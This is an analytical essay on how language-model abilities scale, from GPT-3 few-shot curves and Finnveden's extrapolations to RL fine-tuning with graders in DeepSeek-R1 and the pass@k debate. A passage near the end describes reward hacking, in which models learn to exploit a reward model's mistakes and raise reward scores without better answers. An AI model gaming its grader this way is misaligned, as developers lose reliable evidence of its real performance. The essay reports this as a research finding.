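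The evidence on prompts therefore supports his demand for better querying. If GPT-3 could do much better on WiC and number sorting than the first reasonable prompt suggested, a system that relied on such prompts would waste much of the model's ability. But this also makes the flat curves poor evidence for the other option in his conclusion, a non-transformer model, because a bad prompt can lower the score of a capable network. On QuAC and the other reading-comprehension tests, nobody had yet shown whether the prompt or the model caused the low scores.

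His case for a separate controller still had a gap. The LAMBADA results suggest that the ability to understand a request improves with model size. If larger models became good enough at working out what people want from an ordinary prompt, scaling alone would improve querying, and no other module would be needed.

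## What larger models did to the few-shot curves

GPT-3's curves stopped at 175 billion parameters, so nostalgebraist and dxu could only argue about how they would continue. In late 2020, Lukas Finnveden, who studies forecasts of advanced AI, worked out a way to extend them. Google and OpenAI then built larger models, whose results showed how accurate his extrapolations were.

### From a test score to a computing budget

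Finnveden's method has four steps. The science quiz OpenBookQA makes a good worked example, because nostalgebraist had put it among the flat tasks.

1. Rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result as 1: (score − chance) / (maximum − chance). OpenBookQA questions have four options, so chance is 25 percent. Take the maximum as 100 for simplicity. The model with 13 billion parameters scored 60.8 percent, which becomes 35.8/75, or 0.48. GPT-3's 65.4 percent becomes 0.54.
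2. Plot the rescaled scores against loss. Finnveden used the losses that OpenAI had measured. The formula linking computation to loss gives roughly 1.96 for the smaller model and 1.73 for GPT-3, a fall of 12 percent.
3. Extend the line. The best fine-tuned system scored 87.2 percent, or 0.83 after rescaling, so GPT-3 is 0.29 short. The last increase in size added 0.061. At that rate it takes about 4.7 more such increases, each cutting loss by another 12 percent, which brings the loss to 0.96.
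4. Convert loss back into computation. Each increase multiplies the training computation by 13.5, so 4.7 of them multiply it by more than 200,000.

A trend drawn through only two points is unreliable, so Finnveden used the results from all eight models. He grouped the tests into 11 categories to average out noise, and fitted s-shaped curves as well as straight lines, since scores have to level off near the maximum. Where he knew how well people did on a test, he set the maximum about 5 percent above that. Most categories improved at similar rates as loss fell. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, where scores hardly improved until the largest models. He estimated that near-maximum scores on all the tests would need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training computation, and more likely than not 100,000 to a million times.

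So Finnveden saw a fairly clear trend in the same data, but a very expensive one.

His choice of loss for the horizontal axis matters more than it may seem. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a chart of scores against parameters shows what happens when the model grows and its reading does not. In 2022 DeepMind published a formula, known by the name of its Chinchilla model, that separates the two effects:

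loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 the size term comes to about 0.06 and the data term to 0.25. DeepMind fitted the formula to other models and other text, so these values are rough. But if they are anywhere near right, an infinitely large GPT-3 trained on the same text would have removed only a fifth of the loss that was left to remove. Some of the flatness that nostalgebraist saw probably came from a shortage of text. Scaling alone, which includes adding data, had more room than his charts suggested.

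The formula also shows a weakness in the extrapolation. Scaling can't reduce loss below the formula's first term, 1.69, but the OpenBookQA line above requires a loss of 0.96. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they refer to different text split into different tokens. Still, a straight line may well require a loss below the entropy of text. Finnveden saw this problem and guessed that test scores would keep improving with computation even after loss began to level off.

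### Where the next models landed

Google's PaLM, published in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Its few-shot scores were a clean test of scaling alone because the model had only been pretrained. Finnveden added these scores to his chart in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* without changing the old s-curves. PaLM's average score was right on trend.

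The separate categories are more interesting, because they can be set beside nostalgebraist's sorting of the tasks two years earlier.

| nostalgebraist's view in 2020 | Tasks | Finnveden's category | PaLM against the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | Above |
| Flat | PIQA, OpenBookQA | Common-sense reasoning | On it |
| Flat | Most reading-comprehension tests | Reading | On it |
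| Flat | ANLI | ANLI | Large gain, about what an s-curve allows |
| Encouraging | Filling in a word or an ending | Cloze and completion | Below |
| Encouraging | Winogrande | Winograd | Below |

No category containing the tasks he had identified as flat fell below its curve, but two categories containing tasks he had found encouraging did. He was no better than chance here at judging which curves had room to improve, and arguably worse.

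The SuperGLUE category could have risen without any gain on WiC, because it also contains COPA, BoolQ, CB and WSC. But WiC did eventually improve. In a 2022 survey of such cases, Jason Wei and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 and Chinchilla had done no better than guessing on WiC, while the largest PaLM model beat chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on WiC because it reads from left to right, but PaLM does too. PaLM still scored below BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model more than a thousand times smaller, so nostalgebraist was right about the gap on this task, though not about the flat curve.

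The gain on ANLI needs a different caution, because people wrote its questions to fool particular older transformers. If they had repeated the full procedure with PaLM, they would have looked for new questions that fool it, and PaLM would presumably have scored lower on those.

PaLM's results looked like slightly slow progress to Finnveden. They fell on a curve fitted to models from 2020, and he thought two years of better training methods should have put them above it. He also warned against reading much into the average, since the weight given to each category was arbitrary.

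In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, though the evidence for both was weaker. Google reported PaLM-2's scores with one solved example in the prompt instead of several, and the model's size was known only from a press leak, which implied about 23 times GPT-3's computation. Its results repeated PaLM's pattern. For GPT-4, at an estimated 63 times GPT-3's computation, OpenAI had published scores on only four of the more than 20 tests. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, below it on Winogrande and DROP (reading combined with arithmetic), and on it for HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues). OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4, so even a perfect match would not have shown what pretraining did by itself. Developers have since trained most famous models to follow instructions and then rewarded them for good answers, so high scores from these models are evidence for fine-tuning as much as for scale.

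After switching to the Chinchilla formula, Finnveden estimated that reaching 90 percent of the maximum would take about ten times more computation, and reaching 95 percent about a thousand times more. This is much less than he estimated in 2020. By these estimates, going from 90 to 95 percent would take far more computation than reaching 90 percent.

A language researcher who debated Finnveden thought that top scores on these tests would prove little. On many of them, the people who wrote the answers disagree with one another, so the human score mostly measures how ambiguous the questions are. Once models match that score, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. In this researcher's view, human-level scores on SuperGLUE showed that the humans were unreliable rather than that the model was reliable. Finnveden agreed that high scores would not be enough to automate a profession such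 as journalism, but still counted the speed at which models master dozens of tests as evidence about the speed of progress in general. Both points seem right, but the researcher's matters more for an AGI component, because other parts of the system would depend on how it handles the odd cases that count as noise in such tests.

PaLM showed that nostalgebraist's premise, that few-shot scores show no clear trend toward human level, is wrong about pretrained transformers. A narrower claim still holds, that a very large model given only a prompt can perform worse than a small fine-tuned one.

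### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. This was the same theory dxu had proposed earlier, now with a name and many more examples.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. janus had made a similar point about long answers that a single wrong token ruins. If a model gets each of n tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on such an answer is pⁿ. The table shows how this score changes when each larger model halves the error per token.

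| Tokens right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 78% |

The first column improves evenly, while the last stays at zero and then rises sharply. A small test can make the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that has learned nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols in each answer, the jump largely gave way to steady improvement.

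Scores on multiple-choice tests can also jump when a model improves gradually. On a question with two options, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 30 to 49 percent and still be marked wrong. Two more percentage points would make its answer right. Scoring the probability itself would show all of the improvement.

A reader of Finnveden's post had another explanation for the jumps in arithmetic and word puzzle scores. Language models receive text as tokens, not single characters, so a number may reach the network as one or two arbitrary codes. In his view, the hard part is learning the codes rather than doing the sums, so the score rises sharply once a model has memorized enough of them. He predicted that writing numbers digit by digit would smooth the curve and let much smaller models match GPT-3. Unlike the scoring explanation, this one attributes the jump to what the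 model has learned.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are correct, nostalgebraist and dxu were each half right. Larger models mostly make slightly fewer errors per token, as nostalgebraist believed. But users need the whole answer to be correct, and a program whose success rate rises from 1% to 75% has become useful, even if its per-token accuracy improved gradually.

Task scores have been hard to forecast even where the underlying progress was smooth. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) contrasts the well-established laws for pretraining loss with those for performance on particular tasks, where researchers still had little consensus even on how to approach the problem. Early attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or computation often gave noisy results. A public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse also found some where scores fell with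 model size and then rose, or rose and then fell. A line drawn through eight points may therefore be a poor forecast, whether it slopes up or down.

### What the examples in a prompt do

The value of few-shot prompting to a larger system depends on whether the solved examples teach the model something new or only help it recognize a task it learned in pretraining. If they only help it recognize tasks, prompting can't add abilities beyond those the model acquired in pretraining.

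In his original post, *GPT-3*, nostalgebraist (2020) used arithmetic to separate the two. If the model had learned real arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, it should not need 50 solved sums to know what a plus sign means, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. If it instead had a general ability to work out any formal system from examples, it could also learn a "fake arithmetic" where the symbols mean something else. He called this second possibility "wild" for a language model and doubted it. The chart of SuperGLUE scores against the number of examples seemed to support him, because scores rose from zero examples to one and were pretty flat afterwards.

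Sewon Min and colleagues produced strong evidence for recognition in 2022. They took prompts made of solved examples and replaced the correct answers with random ones, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Across a dozen models, including GPT-3, performance on many classification and multiple-choice tasks barely dropped. The models can't have been learning the task from those answers. They were apparently using the examples to identify the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the format of the answer.

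In 2023, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was marked negative and every negative one positive. Smaller models kept giving the usual labels. The largest models gave the reversed ones, even though these contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. The task resembles the fake arithmetic that nostalgebraist had proposed, but with labels instead of sums.

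The GPT-3 paper had hinted at this in an experiment that nostalgebraist found more remarkable than most of the others. The researchers defined six invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and asked GPT-3 to use each one in a sentence. It succeeded every time. He was puzzled that they had tested only six words when they had run full statistics on dozens of duller tasks.

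Later work has made the line between prompting and training look thinner. Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google showed in 2025 that the effect of a prompt on one layer of a transformer can be written exactly as a change to that layer's weights. Let a be what the attention mechanism passes on for a question alone, a′ what it passes on when examples come first, and W the weight matrix that acts on it next. Then

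W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

The layer behaves as if its weights had been adjusted for this question, although the stored weights don't change and the adjustment lasts only as long as the prompt is there. This equivalence is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any examples, including useless ones. It shows how a fixed network can act like one that has just had some training, but not that the adjustment helps.

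The best reading is that prompts do both, and that larger models learn better from examples. Larger models also perform better without examples. As nost noted from janus's experiments, they get a greater share of their final few-shot performance from a plain statement of the task, and less from the examples. Either way, the prompt becomes a better interface as models grow, with no separate module involved, which weakens the case for a controller.

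Ten examples can't show a model what to do in every unusual case. The language researcher who debated Finnveden argued that a model fills such gaps by predicting how a similar text would normally continue. A human assistant fills them by understanding what the employer wants. The two approaches usually give the same result, but they differ in unusual cases, and this makes the model less reliable. Choosing representative prompts then becomes as hard as choosing representative training data used to be. Finnveden conceded that he did not expect any job to be automated by describing it to a very powerful language model and adding ten examples.

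### Rarer failures, or milder ones?

nostalgebraist reviewed his 2020 post some time after the 2021 draft, and probably before PaLM. He thought it "holds up well in hindsight". He still considered few-shot results "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive", and still thought that matching BERT with a model of GPT-3's size was, if anything, an accidental argument against prompting. He took back the remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020, because it is worth knowing what happens across such a large gap in scale even if nothing new does. He also admitted to having been too sure that scaled-up transformers are fundamentally like small ones. He continued to believe it, but had written as though everyone agreed.

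The 2021 draft states that belief most sharply. Larger models go on for longer before they fail, nost wrote, but when they fall "they fall exactly as hard". In nost's example, a GPT-3 text began as a near-perfect copy of a Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. Then, in the plot summary, the headmaster, Dumbledore, died and later turned up in a hospital wing, and the text ended as a cheerful review recommending the film. Nost predicted that GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake a little less often.

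The draft compares this to building a square wave out of smooth ones. Adding more waves improves the fit almost everywhere and narrows the overshoot next to each jump, but the overshoot's height stays at about 9 percent of the jump's.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google researchers, bears on the first half of this claim. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures, in families of four closely related prompts. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and they could get at least one answer right in every family. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and the variants within a family, they averaged 85.8 percent.

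Thinly scattered errors would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or 89 percent. If all the mistakes had fallen in a few families that the model could not handle at all, the consistent score would have stayed close to 97 percent, and those families would have had no right answers.

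The pattern is starker in weaker models. In a comparison of 12 models, every model could find a right answer in at least 98.5 percent of the families, but the least consistent one succeeded in only 18.6 percent under the stricter rule. This is very nearly the unpredictable kind of failure that nostalgebraist complained about. The comparison also shows that the fault shrinks as models get better, which he had granted, though he had not expected it to shrink so much.

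The exam can't show whether the remaining failures are "exactly as hard". Kelly and colleagues marked answers right or wrong, with no scale for how absurd a wrong one was. They also picked questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would surprise people, so the failures they found were bound to look silly. And 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, an ability GPT-3 did not have at all, and miscounting mugs in a photograph is a more ordinary mistake than bringing a dead man back to life halfway through a plot.

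The type of error also affects what a designer can do about it. If a model is wrong 3 percent of the time and its mistakes on a question are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.3 percent. Repetition doesn't help if the model misreads the same picture the same way every time. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, so visual errors may be harder to reduce.

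## Fine-tuning steered by another module

Nostalgebraist said that transformers would need a more effective way of being queried, and gave "fine-tuning controlled by another module" as an example. Developers now train nearly every leading model in a way that roughly fits that description, using reinforcement learning against a grader. The grader can be a second neural network trained to predict what people prefer, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

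This training is what the 2020 argument called for if it only draws out abilities the network already gained in pretraining, because it is then a way of querying the network in the sense he meant. If it creates new abilities, then transformers were missing more than a good interface, and his argument understated the problem.

### Learning what people prefer

No simple program can tell whether a summary is good, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. A reward model turns these preferences into scores.

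1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of requests.
3. Developers take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a single number. They train this copy to give the preferred answers higher numbers.
4. They fine-tune the original language model by reinforcement learning, with that number as the reward.

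The third step usually assumes that a person's choice depends on the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

With equal scores, the formula gives 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

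Researchers at OpenAI had already tried this on GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared. A few thousand human judgments were enough to make GPT-2's writing more cheerful or more descriptive. When they trained it to summarize, it mostly learned to copy sentences from the input and skip the preamble. A version of nostalgebraist's remedy therefore existed when he proposed it, but it had worked for style and barely worked for more difficult tasks.

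A language model can supply the preferences instead of people. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe training a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3. They had V3 compare each pair four times, shuffling which answer came first in case the order affected the result, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the overall lengths of winning and losing answers, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favor longer answers.

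### Learning from a program that checks answers

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final number with the known solution. For programming, it runs unit tests, which check whether the model's code produces the correct outputs for given inputs. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. The score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

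Guo and colleagues trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting directly from a pretrained network. Each update goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's mean score in standard deviations: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
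4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58.

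For every weight in the network, the algorithm calculates how a small increase would change the probability of each answer's tokens. It multiplies these effects by the advantages, adds them up, and adjusts the weight slightly to favour the correct answers. Each correct answer here counts three times as much in the update as each wrong one. If six of the eight answers had been correct, each of the two wrong ones would have counted more than each correct one.

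The algorithm keeps changes to the model small in two ways. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion from its starting value, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself.

The grader scores only the final result, so training reinforces or discourages every token in an answer equally. If the model reasons perfectly and then miscopies the last number, its good steps become less likely too. Over many answers these errors mostly average out, because sound steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

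But if all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts gets at least one correct answer in 56 percent of such groups. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that falls to 1.6 percent. The method can only build on solutions that the model already sometimes finds, so it depends on good pretraining.

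### What the training added at a fixed size

Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, on a single try. Afterwards the model, now called R1-Zero, solved 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor, and 86.7 percent when the researchers took its most common answer to each problem. Training did not change the number of parameters. The model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts, over 10,400 steps with 512 answers each.

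Part of the gain came from longer chains of thought. The model was instructed only to reason before answering, and these chains grew to thousands of tokens during training. When the researchers doubled the maximum length late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped.

The full DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, with other fine-tuning before and between them. In the first round, the graders were mainly programs that checked answers. The second round kept these programs and added reward models near its end. Comparing scores before and after each round shows what each kind of grader improved.

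| Test | What it measures | Before round 1 | After | Before round 2 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following exact instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answers to general requests, as judged by a model | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
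| Arena-Hard | Harder general requests, as judged by a model | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training with checked answers mostly improved mathematics and programming, with little change on general requests. Training with reward models mostly improved general requests and had little effect on mathematics and programming. Some of the last gain on Arena-Hard may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had collected the reward model's training preferences using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Still, the model improved at roughly what each grader measured and changed little elsewhere.

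Smaller models have made similar gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, raising its score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, from 34.5 to 76.3 percent. But the starting scores in such comparisons probably understate what the pretrained models can do. Yue and colleagues gave these models no solved examples, and they often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. This is the first of nostalgebraist's two biases, in which a capable model scores poorly because it has not grasped what the tester wants. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise finds that short training runs mostly teach formatting.

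### Counting more than one attempt

A model whose score rises from 10 to 28 percent may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same ones more dependably. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each try will almost always fail it on an ordinary test. In 100 independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.

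Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute how often k of them chosen at random would include a correct one. The formula is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the group of eight answers with two correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 percent.

If training only makes solutions the model could already produce more probable, the trained model should do better on the first try, but the untrained version should catch up as k, the number of tries, grows. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead.

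### The case that training only draws out ability

Yue and colleagues found that the untrained models eventually overtook the trained ones. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, giving them up to 1,024 tries. The most detailed results come from the 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 2,000 hard mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

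| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the model's accuracy on a single try nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 tries fell by 5 points. By step 150, the model had made most of its single-try gains on new problems, while the share it could solve within 256 tries had fallen by less than a point. After that, it kept improving on the training problems but hardly improved on new ones, which suggests that it was overfitting to a small training set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training added no new solutions than that training necessarily destroys old ones.

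Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also measured how much probability the pretrained model assigned to some of the trained model's solutions. These solutions resembled ones the pretrained model was already likely to write.

With enough tries, a model can hit the right number by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six on AIME. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing a full set of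 unit tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

A later paper, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved every one of them within 64 tries, and a single random try succeeded 23.5 percent of the time.

Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k above the pretrained model's at every k tested. This makes sense because the stronger model's solutions can contain steps the weaker one would almost never produce, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce steps the model produces itself.

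### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that they had stopped training too early. Researchers at NVIDIA built a method called ProRL for much longer training runs, with measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference copy. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the model could solve some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles for the first time, but plateaued on other tasks.

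Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a team that included NVIDIA researchers, then tested the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), with up to 16,384 tries per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time on a single try, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model still led at the largest number of tries reported.

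Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, so one model can easily solve it when the other doesn't. But chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

The possibility of lucky guesses is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues gave models up to 8,192 tries at some mathematics problems, enough for random guessing to find almost any AIME answer. They also found that training often made a model's final answers less varied. A model that guesses more varied answers will hit more right ones by accident, so part of the apparent loss may come from fewer lucky guesses.

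The ProRL experiments are also limited as evidence for the 2020 argument because their starting model was not purely pretrained. It had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions by distillation. The experiments therefore show what more reinforcement learning adds to a model that already has some of its benefits, but they can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

### When an improbable solution counts as a new ability

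Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. With unlimited tries, any model would eventually write any correct solution, so training could never add to the problems it can solve. Asking whether training adds new abilities therefore only makes sense for a limited number of tries. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, saying that it "drew out" an ability is technically defensible but misleading in practice.

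Because errors compound, improving each step can produce a change this large. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely for an experiment to detect. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the whole problem 35 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities this way, by making the model more reliable at simpler tasks it can already solve.

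The evidence on whether models combine skills like this is mixed, though less contradictory than it first appears. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these gains did not reliably carry over to problems combining them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that called for a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

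*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, chained so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 percent after this training, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78 and 58 percent. Models seem to need practice at combining skills, and practice on short combinations helps with longer ones. But these scores are averages per attempt, so they don't show whether models without this training could have solved the chains with enough tries.

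*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines models' solutions to a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Trained models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, and built expressions with new structures. They remained weak on some structures, even among those with the same depth of calculation.

Using tools gives a model another way to exceed its initial abilities. To name the nationality of a film's director, a model with a search engine has to identify the director and then search for that person. A thousand separate attempts with one search each won't help, because the second search depends on the result of the first. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions with a search tool, and tested it with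 64 tries per question and up to five rounds of searching.

| 100 questions of each type | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The last row falls short of proving that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, although Zhai and colleagues treat it as proof. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one missed, and failed one that the untrained one solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the trained model would happen about one time in nine. On the mathematics questions, where the training was irrelevant, there were three gains and three losses. Counting both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which is harder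 to attribute to chance. The comparison with imitation is also more convincing. Both forms of training used the same 200 questions, yet on the dependent searches the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation missed, and the reverse happened only once.

*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information. After training, the agents scored higher at every number of tries and solved some prompts they had previously failed.

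Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only draws out existing ones seems to depend on where the model starts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, calls the question unresolved but suggests that training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can take a model past its starting limits. That would fit how the updates are calculated, since a model starts to learn from a problem once easier ones have made an occasional success likely. Short training on familiar mathematics mostly draws out existing ability, while longer training on combined tasks and tools probably adds some, though the measured additions are small. The experiments with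 a clear before-and-after comparison used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish what the far larger training runs at the leading companies have added.

The view that fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already has fits nostalgebraist's side of the 2020 argument best. It would mean that pretrained transformers had the knowledge and prompts failed to get at it. It could support Gwern's side equally well, because scale would then have produced the ability that the grader uncovered. But scaling alone would still not have produced an AGI component. A model that is right once in 100 attempts is useful only if something else can recognize the right answer, and a checker that does this at run time is an addition to the model.

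### Tasks without a reliable grader

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Of these, reliable checking is the hardest to extend to new tasks. They did not use reward models for mathematics and programming because a language model tends to learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. They had no alternative for general requests, so they limited reward hacking by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. They found that more training of that kind could raise the model's reward scores without improving its answers.

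Consistent mistakes in a grader are more harmful than random ones, which cancel out over enough examples. If a reward model slightly overrates confident answers, every update pushes the language model toward confidence, whether or not it is justified, so longer training makes the problem worse.

Guo and colleagues expect this kind of training to take models past human ability on tasks that can be checked reliably, and expect slower progress on tasks such as writing, where a reliable check is hard to build. Automatic graders would tend to make models better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, because they give developers an inexpensive and dependable way to improve performance only on the former.

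Judging research plans is an open-ended task that a model would need to do to direct research by itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test keeps only judgments in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the final labels 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

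A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might well raise both scores. Such a grader would still be hard to build, even with unlimited effort from models. If experts disagree with the final labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs they feel strongly about, any reward model trained on their preferences will inherit a good deal of disagreement.

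A model could still become good at open-ended work by training on checkable tasks and transferring the skill, as Amodei expects. DeepSeek's first round of such training offers little support for this, since scores on general requests barely moved. But that was one early model trained on a narrow range of tasks, and Amodei expects the transfer to come from training on a broad range.

### How well this fits the 2020 wording

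Another module does steer the fine-tuning, and it can be very simple. DeepSeek used a program that compares two numbers. Although this program has no knowledge of language, the network learned under its control to write long chains of thought, recheck its work and try other approaches. This bears on nostalgebraist's worry that whatever operates a language model inside a larger system may have no knowledge of language.

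The grader controls less of the training than his phrase suggests. It determines which answers the training reinforces, but people chose DeepSeek's questions, wrote the scoring rules and decided when to stop. A module that ran the whole process would have to identify which ability the larger system lacked and find or invent tasks that teach it.

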